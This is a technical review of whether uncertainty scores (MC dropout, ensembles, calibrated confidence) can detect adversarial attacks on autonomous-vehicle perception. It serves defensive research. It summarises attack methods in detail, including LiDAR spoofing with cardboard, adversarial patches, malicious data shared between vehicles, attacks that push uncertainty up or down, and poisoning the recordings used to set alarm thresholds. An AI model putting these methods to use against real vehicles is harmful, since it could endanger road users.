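Neither paper compared single-pass entropy with MC dropout, so it is unclear what its extra passes would add. Using mutual information could avoid flagging pixels that are merely ambiguous, such as those along the edge of a pavement, but it would not help with large areas that the model confidently misclassifies.

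Consistency checks are an alternative to sampling. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports an ROC-AUC of 99.9% against a multi-step attack on BDD100k, a driving-image dataset. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to detecting about 98% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The figure applies only to the kind of attacker the study considered, but no sampling-based alarm in these tests has a comparable result on driving scenes.

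### Randomness that weakens the attack

Random passes can help even without an alarm, because an attack tuned to one fixed network may fail when the network keeps changing.

Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, placed two A3-sized pieces of cardboard near a parked car. The cardboard added LiDAR points that changed the position and direction of the car's detected box. The prediction module, which forecasts how other road users will move, then wrongly predicted that the parked car would pull out. The approaching vehicle's planner reacted, for example by braking suddenly. With a real test car and a 32-beam LiDAR, the attack succeeded in 18 of 20 runs at 5 or 10 km/h.

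Lou and colleagues compared defences on 400 attacked scenes based on nuScenes. Their collision rate was the share of cases in which the parked car's predicted path crossed the approaching vehicle's planned path; no cars actually collided. MC dropout with five runs of the perception model cut the collision rate from 40% to 18%.

The other defences reduced the rate by less. Retraining the prediction model on attacked data cut it only to 35%. A check for changes of direction too sharp for a real car flagged 44.5% of the attacked scenes, and correcting the suspicious data cut the rate to 25%. An existing consistency check called PercepGuard flagged only 4 of the 400 scenes. Lou and colleagues still preferred the direction check because it needed much less computation than dropout.

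The fall to 18% is encouraging, but it does not show that uncertainty can detect the attack. The study used the dropout runs only to disturb the attack and did not compare an uncertainty score with a threshold. The result also does not show how dropout affects predictions without an attack.

The attacker knew the perception, tracking and prediction models but had apparently planned the cardboard positions without dropout. An attacker who knew about the dropout could search for positions that work on average over many random passes. Lou and colleagues used a similar search to find positions that would work at different speeds.

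A newer defence, *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), combines this kind of randomness with a measure of disagreement to protect camera-based object detectors against adversarial patches. It turns random noise into small changes to the weights of an existing detector, creating ten different detectors in the main set-up. Each detector applies its own random transformation to the image. The system trains only on clean images, so it does not depend on examples of attacks.

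A patch that hides a stop sign usually works by lowering the detector's confidence below the threshold for reporting an object. Lowering the threshold would recover the sign, but it would also let through false objects that the detector had rightly discarded. Wu and colleagues distinguish hidden signs from false objects by objectness variance, which measures how much the detectors' estimates vary on whether a box contains anything.

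Suppose three of the ten detectors give a patched stop sign a confidence of 0.9 and the other seven give it 0.05. The average is about 0.3, nearly the same as for a shadow that gets 0.3 from all ten. But the variance is 0.15 for the sign and zero for the shadow, so the system can restore the sign and still discard the shadow. This partly addresses removal attacks, but some of the detectors must still produce a box.

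Running all ten detectors on every frame cut the speed on an embedded computer from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a second mode, which normally runs one detector and starts the others only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. This mode may miss a sign that was hidden from the beginning, because the sign might never have been tracked.

The attacker in this study is much better informed than in the tests of MC dropout. The stronger of two attackers knows the whole defence except the random noise drawn while the car is driving. Wu and colleagues report better protection than five other defences in tests using synthetic patches, printed patches and a driving simulator. In the on-demand mode, the simulated vehicle could still stop safely at a patched stop sign. Wu and colleagues mainly measure the attack's success rate and detection accuracy on clean images,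 because the defence is meant to recover objects rather than warn the driver.

Earlier researchers had used randomly generated weights to protect LiDAR detectors, but Wu and colleagues found that varying the weights alone was not enough against patches on camera images, so they added the image transformations. MC dropout varies only the network, so it may have the same limitation.

### Data from other vehicles

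In collaborative detection, vehicles may share raw sensor data or the internal features of their networks instead of finished object lists. The receiving car can run this data through its own model, so sampling is possible. But Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rejected MC dropout and ensembles in *Uncertainty Quantification for Collaborative Object Detection Under Adversarial Attacks* because repeated runs take too long for real-time use.

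The TUQCP framework learns to estimate uncertainty in a single pass. An extra branch of the network predicts how far the corners of each box may be from their true positions. Conformal prediction, which uses validation data to set error ranges, then adjusts these estimates. TUQCP also includes adversarial training, so its results do not isolate the effect of measuring uncertainty.

Huang and colleagues tested it on V2X-Sim, a dataset of LiDAR recordings at intersections. In the standard set-up, two of six participants sent data altered by a 25-step attack. The table gives average precision for DiscoNet, one of the six detection models they tested. Average precision falls when a model misses objects or detects ones that aren't there. A predicted box counts as correct here if its overlap with the true box is at least 50%.

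| Version of DiscoNet | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.84 | 25.27 |
| With the learned uncertainty branch | 68.82 | 40.94 |
| With all of TUQCP | 54.48 | 47.74 |

TUQCP improved the six models' accuracy under attack by an average of 80.41% over the unprotected versions. With DiscoNet, most of the gain comes from the learned branch. But the full framework also cut accuracy without an attack from 70.84 to 54.48, which is a large loss for a car that is rarely attacked.

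With TUQCP, Huang and colleagues train the model to be accurate and to have low uncertainty under attack. That makes sense if the boxes really are better, but an alarm needs a score that rises under attack. Their uncertainty measures also require the true positions of the objects, which a car on the road does not have.

The attackers in this study had full access to the model and to TUQCP, but they used it to cause wrong classes or wrong box positions and did not try to manipulate the uncertainty estimate. The tests therefore show how well accuracy holds up against a strong attacker, but not whether the attacker could evade an uncertainty check.

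A defence can also sample the vehicles instead of the network. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide the vehicles into two groups in each frame, run detection on each group's shared data, and compare both results with the last frame judged reliable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the detected boxes in consecutive frames was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

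Repeated splits also reveal how many vehicles are malicious. If k vehicles are malicious and the groups are random, each attacker has an even chance of being outside a given group. The probability that the group contains no attackers is then about 2⁻ᵏ. If a share η of the checks succeeds, the number of attackers is therefore

k ≈ log₂(1/η)

For example, if a quarter of the checks succeed, the formula gives two attackers. In a test with five vehicles, two of them malicious, the observed share was 25.8% after 29 frames. The system then looks for vehicles that were almost never in a successful group. As evidence builds up, it groups the most suspicious vehicles together, which separates them from the honest ones faster.

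The method needed 2.5 checks per frame on average and restored detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack. It can also identify which vehicle sent the bad data, which a high dropout score on the combined data would not show. Yu and colleagues do not assume that the receiving car's own data are genuine, but they do assume that the first frame is correct and that the same vehicles remain malicious. An attack already under way when the cars begin sharing data could therefore corrupt the reference.

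### Which results could support an alarm?

The table compares the studies by what they measured and what the attacker knew.

| Study | Method and passes | What the researchers measured | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallyburton and colleagues | MC dropout, number of passes not in the main text | Higher uncertainty in example maps | Unaware of the uncertainty check |
| Lekhak and colleagues | MC dropout, 100 passes | Scores for one attacked image | Unaware of the uncertainty check |
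| Lou and colleagues | MC dropout, 5 passes, no alarm | Collision rate | The driving models, but apparently not the dropout |
| Maag and Fischer; Maag and colleagues | Class probabilities, 1 pass | Detection accuracy, and true positives at 5% false positives | The network, but not the detector |
| Wu and colleagues | Ten generated detectors | Attack success and accuracy on clean images | Everything except the random noise |
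| Huang and colleagues | Learned uncertainty branch, 1 pass | Detection accuracy and quality of the uncertainty estimates | The whole system, but did not target uncertainty |

The strongest evidence for random variation thus shows that it can make attacks fail. The evidence for MC dropout as an alarm on driving data is one promising LiDAR result without detection rates, so an engineer could not use it to estimate how many attacks the alarm would miss.

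Measuring those rates well would take a lot of clean data. If a detector raised no false alarms on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, that would show with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate was below about 0.6%. To show at the same confidence that it raises less than one false alarm an hour at 30 frames a second, it would have to process about 324,000 independent clean frames without an alarm. Three hours of video contain that many frames, but they would not be independent, so the test would need far more driving.

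## Can an attacker manipulate the uncertainty score?

Most attackers want the perception model to produce a wrong output, and any change in the uncertainty score is a side effect. But an attacker can also target the score without changing the output. An overconfidence attack lowers the score so that the vehicle accepts an output it should have rejected, while an underconfidence attack raises the score so that the vehicle rejects correct outputs.

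If U(x) is the score for an input x, and the attacker can add a change δ of size at most ε, the two goals are:

- **Overconfidence attack:** minimise U(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- **Underconfidence attack:** maximise U(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, classify attacks on uncertainty estimates using standard computer security terms. Overconfidence attacks breach integrity because the system relies on bad information, while underconfidence attacks breach availability because they make a working system unusable.

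Suppose heavy rain blurs a cyclist and the model labels the shape a road sign. The passes disagree, so the uncertainty score is high and the car should slow down. An attacker with access to the camera stream adds a faint pattern that makes every pass agree on "road sign", which removes the warning while the label stays wrong. In an underconfidence attack, the road is clear and the model detects everything correctly, but a faint pattern makes the passes disagree, so the car brakes or hands control to the driver unnecessarily.

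### Attacks that leave the labels alone

An attack that changes only the uncertainty score can use smaller changes than a label attack because it doesn't have to move the input across a decision boundary. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) tested such an attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack lowered the network's confidence in correct predictions and raised it in wrong ones, without changing the labels. The attacker had to know which predictions were correct. In the tests below, however, the attacker could see only the target network's labels and planned the changes on separate ResNet-50 networks.

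The table shows the error rate for a user who accepts only the most confident predictions, averaged over every possible acceptance rate. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, this average would equal the network's overall error rate, shown in the last column.

| Network and method | No attack | Under attack | If confidence carried no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V2, single pass | 9.0% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
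| MobileNet V2, MC dropout, 10 passes | 9.5% | 27.5% | 28.4% |
| MobileNet V2, MC dropout, 30 passes | 9.5% | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| ResNet-50, single pass | 7.0% | 45.7% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-50, deep ensemble of five | 6.4% | 38.1% | 22.4% |

With MC dropout, the attack made confidence almost useless for telling correct predictions from wrong ones, and using 30 passes instead of 10 did not help. The single networks and the ensemble did worse because they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 5% of its range and typically used about half of that. A limit of 0.5%, or about 1/255, was enough to raise the dropout network's figure to 21%.

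Keeping the dropout passes secret would offer little protection. When the attacker had full access and could make larger changes, targeting the ordinary single-pass confidence did more damage than targeting the dropout score.

### MC dropout, deep ensembles and a single-pass method

Galil and El-Yaniv used predictive entropy as the dropout score, so their results don't show whether a measure of disagreement between passes would resist attack better. Ledda and colleagues measured both the variance of the passes and the entropy. They ran overconfidence attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with full access to the networks and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

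Both scores fell steeply while accuracy stayed the same. The most effective attack made the passes agree more strongly on the label the network had already predicted. Pushing the image towards a wrong label was less efficient at first, because the score rose as the image crossed the decision boundary and fell only afterwards.

They also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. Without an attack, rejecting the most uncertain images removed mostly the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 ones, as intended. As the attacker made larger changes to the unfamiliar images, the order eventually reversed and the familiar images were rejected first.

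Ledda and colleagues concluded that MC dropout was the most robust of the methods and that deep ensembles were, surprisingly, the least robust. With the largest change, the variance fell to around 10⁻⁶ for an ensemble of five networks and 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. That difference may not matter much in a car, because both could be well below any practical alarm threshold.

Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles were more resilient than single networks, and that larger ensembles were more resilient than smaller ones. Ensembles could still be less resilient than MC dropout. The black-box tests used different architectures for dropout and ensembles, so we can't tell from the results which is safer.

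The deterministic method, DUQ, needs only one pass. It learns a central point for each class in the network's internal features, assigns each input to the nearest centre and uses the distance to that centre as the uncertainty score. An attack that moves an image close to the wrong centre both changes the label and lowers the score. Ledda and colleagues found DUQ easier to attack than MC dropout, because an attack on MC dropout has to get past a region where the score rises.

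### Why object edges stay uncertain

A segmentation model gives every pixel its own uncertainty score, and the attacker has to lower all of them. Ledda and colleagues tried this on Pascal-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object plus background. They added dropout at a rate of 10% to an already trained network and allowed changes of up to 2/255.

An attack that minimised the variance lowered it across most of the image but had less effect along the edges of objects. Ledda and colleagues suggest this is because the predicted class has to change abruptly at an edge. A pixel there has neighbours from two classes, and its features fit both, so it is hard to make the passes agree.

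The attacker can avoid this problem by removing the edges. When the attack pushed every pixel towards the most common class, usually background, the uncertainty fell across the whole image. Pushing the pixels towards a wrong class chosen on another basis did not lower the uncertainty nearly as much, even though it changed the labels over a large area.

This evidence consists of example images rather than average scores, but it is worrying for driving. The attack that lowered the uncertainty score most also erased the objects, and a false empty road is an especially dangerous output to trust. An engineer could treat the absence of any uncertain edges in busy traffic as suspicious, but an attacker who knew about this check could leave some in place.

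### Raising the score

Ledda and colleagues defined underconfidence attacks in 2023 but did not test them. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo tested them in *Calibration Attacks* (2024) on several datasets, including one of German traffic signs. Their attacker could query the classifier but had no access to its weights. The attack cut a ResNet's average confidence from 98% to 59% and left its accuracy at 97%. Half of the attacks needed no more than about 100 queries.

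Lowering the network's confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For signs classified with about 90% confidence, the median attack needed 8 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 63 to raise it by about as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because going from 90% to 99% cuts the remaining doubt by a factor of ten, while going from 90% to 80% only doubles it. But lowering confidence also took fewer queries for signs that started at 80%, where the medians were 6 and 13.

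Attacks that manipulate the uncertainty score may also be harder for a first detector to notice. One existing detector had an ROC-AUC of 99% against an ordinary black-box label attack on the traffic signs, but only 83% against the underconfidence version and 50%, no better than guessing, against the overconfidence version. The same detector still reached 95% to 99% when the attacker had full access to the network and used a different attack method, so the weakness depends on the attack.

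Obadinma and colleagues measured the confidence of a single pass. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked the predictive entropy of a small sampled network, trained on MNIST digits with variational inference. They raised the entropy of digits and lowered that of letters, which the network had never seen. Raising entropy was easier. A total change of 0.5 nearly removed the difference between digits and letters, whereas Carlini and Wagner's aware attacker needed 3.68 to change a digit's label and get past a dropout check. The networks are too different for a precise comparison, but these results suggest that a false warning can be much easier to cause than an undetected error.

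An attacker may not need to know much about the network either. In a separate test on a small sampled network that predicts wine quality, Arce and colleagues found that an attacker who did not know the architecture did almost as well as one with full access.

An attacker can also manipulate the model instead of the input. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that whoever trains a network can build in artificial uncertainty for a chosen group of inputs without changing its other outputs. For example, a dishonest supplier could deliver a model that labels one type of road correctly but always reports low confidence there.

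### The uncertainty span

Many engineers already use adversarial training to teach a model to keep its label when an input changes slightly. In *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2026), the group behind the 2023 attacks, argue that it also protects the model's uncertainty score.

They measure the protection with the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest scores an attacker can reach from a given input:

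span(x) = H(f(x + δ↑)) − H(f(x + δ↓))

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities, H is its entropy, and δ↑ and δ↓ are the changes that raise and lower the entropy most. A narrow span limits every attack on the score, whether the aim is a high, low or intermediate value. In practice, researchers estimate both ends by running attacks, so a weak attack makes the span look narrower than it is.

The theoretical argument covers two classes, A and B, and assumes unlimited training data. Let z be the true probability that an input belongs to A, and α the probability the model gives to A. Ordinary training minimises

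−z log α − (1 − z) log(1 − α)

The minimum is at α = z, so the model reports the true probability. In adversarial training, an attacker can take up to β away from the probability of the correct class, and the loss becomes

−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

When β is below one half, this moves the prediction towards 50% and raises its entropy. For example, if z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, the model outputs 0.77 instead of 0.95, and the entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.54 nats.

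Ledda and colleagues give two reasons why the span should shrink. Entropy is highest at the decision boundary, and a model that resists label changes also makes that boundary harder to reach. An attacker trying to lower the entropy has further to go because it starts higher.

The second reason adds little in the example, because higher entropy alone makes almost no difference. An attacker who can shift the probability by 0.2 either way can move the adversarially trained model's probability between 0.57 and 0.97, an entropy range of 0.55 nats. The same attacker could move an ordinary model's probability between 0.75 and 1, a range of 0.56 nats. The benefit must therefore come from a smaller β, which means the attacker can shift the model's probabilities less.

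### Results on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Pascal-VOC

Ledda and colleagues measured the spans of 15 CIFAR-10 models and 8 ImageNet models, all designed to resist label attacks. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Entropy can be at most 2.30 nats for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 6.91 nats for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The last column shows how many percentage points the model's average confidence on clean images was below its accuracy.

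| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under label attack | Mean span (nats) | Underconfidence on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, narrowest reliable span | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.34 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, best under label attack | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.37 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, worst under label attack | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.82 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, widest span | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.92 | 15 |
| ImageNet, narrowest span | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.35 | 16 |
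| ImageNet, widest span | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.27 | 6 |

One CIFAR-10 model had an even narrower span, 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues mark it as unreliable because its design tends to hide the gradients that their attacks follow. The other spans cover roughly 15% to 40% of the possible range on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 33% on ImageNet. The model with the widest CIFAR-10 span resisted label attacks better than the one with the narrowest, so resistance to label attacks is only a rough guide to the width of the span.

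These 23 models did not include an ordinary one, so the figures do not show how much adversarial training narrowed the span. The Pascal-VOC test compared an ordinary segmentation model with an adversarially trained one. Averaged over all the pixels of an image, the mean span was 2.64 nats for the ordinary model and 0.25 for the adversarially trained one, out of a possible 3.04. The attacker could push the ordinary model's score close to zero or close to the maximum for almost any image.

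The two models also had different architectures, so training may not explain all of the difference. An average over the whole image can hide an attack on one small object, such as a pedestrian.

### The price of a narrower span

Models with narrower spans, which better resist manipulation, also tended to be more underconfident. The CIFAR-10 model with the narrowest reliable span was right about 86% of the time, but its average confidence was about 47%. Apart from the unreliable model, all five CIFAR-10 models with spans below 0.4 were underconfident by at least 27 percentage points, and every model that was underconfident by 15 points or less had a span above 0.55.

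An engineer can compensate for underconfidence by raising the alarm threshold, but the score must still separate good outputs from bad ones. Ledda and colleagues tested a similar ability by using entropy to distinguish ordinary CIFAR-10 images from images of unfamiliar classes. For five of six adversarially trained models, the ROC-AUC fell from 82–84% to 64–68% when an attacker lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images. For the sixth, it fell from 84% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a fall in ROC-AUC from 82% to 65% cuts the share of unfamiliar images caught at a 1% false positive rate from about 15% to 4%.

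When the uncertainty score has a narrow range, small attacks can barely raise it, which also leaves an alarm with less to detect. The version of CLIP that Lu and colleagues retrained is an example. Adversarial training is therefore more clearly useful for judging reliability than for revealing tampering.

The 2026 study also does not show that adversarial training protects a Monte Carlo score, because it used only deterministic models. Its uncertainty score was the entropy of a single pass, which cannot measure disagreement between passes. Ledda and colleagues leave sampled models to future work.

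Other evidence on adversarial training is mixed. Galil and El-Yaniv tested an adversarially trained model and found no significant protection against their attack. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, trained sampled networks on MNIST. Under one attack, designed to raise entropy, accuracy was 89% without any defence, 79% after adversarial training that used only one-step attacks, and 94% after training on a varied mixture of attacks. The varied mixture also did better than one-step training when they used entropy to filter out unfamiliar images while an attacker manipulated it. A carmaker therefore cannot assume that any adversarially trained model will have a trustworthy uncertainty score.

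### What a strong detector would imply

The link between robust models and attack detection also runs in the other direction. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a strong detector could be turned into a strong classifier. Suppose a system either labels an image or rejects it. It counts as robust up to distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, gives either the correct label or a rejection. The following procedure turns it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2:

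1. Run the system on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2. The search covers all images within ε/2 of the altered one, so it must find an accepted image, because the clean image is accepted and lies in that range. Any image it finds is at most ε from the clean one. The system accepts images that close only with the correct label, so the answer is right.

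The search would take far too long to be practical. But Tramèr argues that researchers know of no way to make classifiers much more robust just by using more computation at run time. A detection claim should therefore arouse suspicion if it implies a classifier more robust than any known, even a slow one.

For example, a detector that handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly for all changes up to 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy for changes up to 4/255. The best classifier at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. The claims for the detector by Feinman and colleagues implied an accuracy of at least 43%, above the record of 36%.

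The usual explanation is that researchers tested a few fixed attacks and took the result as a measure of security against all attacks. The theorem makes a high detection rate against every possible small change very hard to believe, but it does not contradict a high rate against an unaware attacker, such as the 95% that Carlini and Wagner measured for dropout on CIFAR-10.

The theorem has limits that matter for vehicles. It requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two inputs is never longer than a route through a third. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels they cover, does not satisfy it. Tramèr also leaves open whether randomness at test time, as in MC dropout, could make models more robust.

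His definition of a robust detector also allows it to reject every altered image, even when the change is harmless. An attacker could then use a faint pattern to trigger a rejection at will, which amounts to an underconfidence attack. A detector that fully meets the definition may therefore give no protection against an attacker who only wants the car to stop.

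## How should the alarm threshold be set, and does calibration survive an attack?

Whether a faint pattern can stop the car depends partly on where the alarm threshold lies. The usual way to set it needs no examples of attacks. Engineers record clean driving, calculate the uncertainty score for each frame and choose a threshold that few of the scores exceed. For n clean frames and a false positive rate α, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

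⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 9,999 frames and α = 1%, this is the 9,900th score, and a new clean frame has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it. The lowest false positive rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a strict threshold needs a lot of data.

The guarantee assumes that the new frame and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Frames from a wet street at night are not exchangeable with recordings from a sunny motorway. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and rain raises the average by one standard deviation. The false positive rate then rises from 1% to about 9%. Raising the threshold by the same amount would bring it back to 1% in the rain, but the alarm would miss more attacks in dry weather. If an attack raises the average score by three standard deviations, the share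 of attacked frames caught on a dry day would fall from 75% to 37%.

Even in constant conditions, the guarantee covers only clean frames. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate could have any true positive rate, because clean data do not show where the scores of attacked frames will lie.

The recordings also need protection. In the example with 9,999 frames, the threshold is the 100th highest score. An attacker who replaces 100 ordinary frames, about three seconds of video, with frames that score extremely high can raise the threshold to the lowest of those 100 scores.

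### Why most alarms would be false

At 30 frames a second, a false positive rate of 1% gives 18 false alarms a minute. Suppose that one frame in 100,000 is attacked and the alarm catches 95% of attacked frames. The probability that an alarm is real is then

(0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00095

or about one in a thousand. Catching every attacked frame would barely change this, because false alarms would still vastly outnumber real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or roughly one false alarm an hour.

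One attacked frame in 100,000 is also a high rate, since it means one every 56 minutes of driving. Most cars will probably never be attacked, so nearly all alarms would be false even with a very good detector.

Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but far less than it would if frames were independent. With independent frames and a false positive rate of 1%, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once every nine hours. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever raises the score in one frame will often raise it in the next. If a false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 18 false alarms a minute come in about 3.6 separate runs, of which about 2.3 last at least three frames.

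Because of the same resemblance, an attack that leaves the score low in one frame will probably leave it low in the next, so a longer attack does not give the alarm many independent chances to detect it.

### Predicting driving failures in a simulator

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Grewal, Tonella and Stocco tested thresholds of this kind on a simulated car. The car used DAVE-2, a network that converts a camera image directly into a steering angle, trained only on sunny drives. The uncertainty score was the variance of the steering outputs. The test contained 265 failures in which the car left the track. Some occurred in rain, snow, fog or darkness, and others in sunshine with networks that the researchers had deliberately made faulty.

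Grewal and colleagues divided each drive into one-second windows and kept the highest score in each. They fitted a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the scores from sunny drives and set thresholds between its 95th and 99.999th percentiles. Fitting a curve makes very strict thresholds possible with little data, whereas taking the 99.999th percentile directly from recorded scores would require about 28 hours of clean driving. But the threshold then depends on the shape of the curve where there are few or no observations.

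A warning had to come one, two or three seconds before the failure. Earlier work in the same simulator indicated that three seconds were enough to prevent a failure at 30 miles an hour, the car's speed in the test. The table gives averages over the three warning times and all three groups of failures. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of failures that the method predicted. SelfOracle and ThirdEye are earlier failure predictors. SelfOracle is based on how well a second network can reconstruct the camera image, and ThirdEye uses maps of where in the image the driving network attends to.

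| Method | Percentile used | Precision | Recall | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, 32 passes | 99 | 37% | 92% | 76% |
| MC dropout, 128 passes | 99 | 36% | 88% | 74% |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 99.9 | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 99.9 | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| SelfOracle | 99 | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 95 | 24% | 88% | 66% |

The last column combines precision P and recall R into one number:

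F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

This formula gives recall much more weight, on the reasoning that a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. It makes MC dropout look better than a driver would find it, since nearly two thirds of its warnings were false. Using 128 passes instead of 32 did not help. MC dropout's recall was 98% one second before a failure and 83% three seconds before.

The deep ensembles did much better, even with only five networks. They also worked well at every percentile tested, whereas MC dropout did worse above the 99th. A carmaker would need a much stricter threshold than the 99th percentile, which would still cause a false alarm about every 100 seconds of clean driving.

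The figures are somewhat optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues chose the best configurations and percentiles using the same simulations on which they report results. Precision in ordinary driving is also hard to infer, because they write in one place that they counted false alarms on sunny drives and in another that they measured precision in anomalous conditions.

More importantly for a second line of defence, none of the failures in the study came from an attack. A strong attack can push all the networks towards the same wrong answer, whereas snow may confuse each one differently. The study is good evidence that a threshold on disagreement can give early warning of bad conditions and faulty models, but it didn't measure how many attacks the same threshold would catch.

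### Calibration error and temperature scaling

A threshold on the uncertainty score does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort N predictions into buckets by confidence and calculate

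ECE = Σₛ (nₛ/N) |accuracyₛ − confidenceₛ|

where nₛ is the number of predictions in bucket s. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 (90%) | 5 points | 3 points |
| 65% | 400 | 280 (70%) | 5 points | 2 points |

The ECE is 5 percentage points. Ledda and colleagues also use a signed version, in which overconfidence in one bucket can cancel underconfidence in another. The signed ECE here would be only 1 point.

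Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce the error. The engineer divides the network's raw outputs z by a constant T before converting them into probabilities:

p = softmax(z/T)

Setting T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. For a detector that scores each class separately, a raw output of 3 gives a confidence of 95% with T = 1 and 82% with T = 2. The engineer chooses the T that gives the correct answers the highest overall probability on held-back examples with known answers. Platt scaling uses two constants, replacing z/T with az + b.

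Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, applied temperature scaling and Platt scaling to a detector that combines LiDAR and camera data and estimates its uncertainty in a single pass. They fitted the scaling constants on 30% of the nuScenes validation data and tested them on the rest, splitting the data in sequence so that few neighbouring frames were split between the two parts. Calibration error, the gap between confidence and the share of detections that were correct, fell from 11.6 to 1.6 with temperature scaling and to 1.0 with Platt scaling. The two accuracy measures stayed at 0.703 and 0.729.

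Beemelmanns and colleagues also installed a LiDAR-only version in a research vehicle, where a display shows the operator how uncertain the model is. They fine-tuned and calibrated that version on their own recordings, but the calibration figures come from nuScenes, not the vehicle. They did not test any attacks.

When each detection has one output, temperature scaling does not change the order of the confidences, so it does not help an alarm separate attacked inputs from clean ones. The rescaling constant of Ledda, Fumera and Roli does not help with this either.

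With Monte Carlo sampling, changing the temperature can change the order in which objects rank as suspicious. Suppose an engineer applies the temperature to each pass before calculating mutual information. Two passes on one object give raw outputs of 10 and 4, and two passes on another give 0.5 and −0.5. With T = 1, mutual information is 0.006 for the first object and 0.030 for the second. With T = 2, it is 0.032 and 0.008, so the first object now looks more suspicious than the second. An engineer who recalibrates a sampled model should therefore measure its detection rates again, since they could get better or worse.

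### What an attack does to calibration

A temperature fitted on clean data is right only for similar data. The underconfidence attack by Obadinma and colleagues left a network's average confidence 38 percentage points below its accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was at least that large. They tested a wide range of existing defences and recalibration methods, along with some of their own defences, and found significant limitations.

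Temperature scaling can't restore calibration after an attack that changes the predicted label. It never changes which class has the highest probability, and with two classes that probability is always at least 50%. If every attacked input is misclassified, accuracy on those inputs is zero, so confidence exceeds accuracy by at least 50 percentage points at any temperature.

MC dropout can lose its calibration even without an attack. A rescaling constant fitted on validation data remains correct only if the variance across passes grows in proportion to the squared errors, and Djupskås and colleagues found that this may not hold. If errors double in a region without training data while the variance stays the same, the constant is too small by a factor of four.

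### Good calibration does not imply good detection

Calibration is an average over many inputs, while detection depends on whether attacked inputs get higher uncertainty scores than clean ones. A model can have either property without the other. Consider two models that label every attacked frame wrongly, with an alarm that goes off when confidence is low:

| Model | Confidence on clean frames | Clean frames labelled correctly | Calibration error on clean frames | Confidence on attacked frames | Can a threshold detect the attacks? |
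|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 0 | 95% | No |
| B | 60% | 99% | 39 points | 55% | Yes, all of them |

Model A is perfectly calibrated on clean data, but its confidence is the same for clean and attacked frames, so no confidence threshold can separate them. A threshold of 57% separates them without error for Model B, even though that model is badly underconfident.

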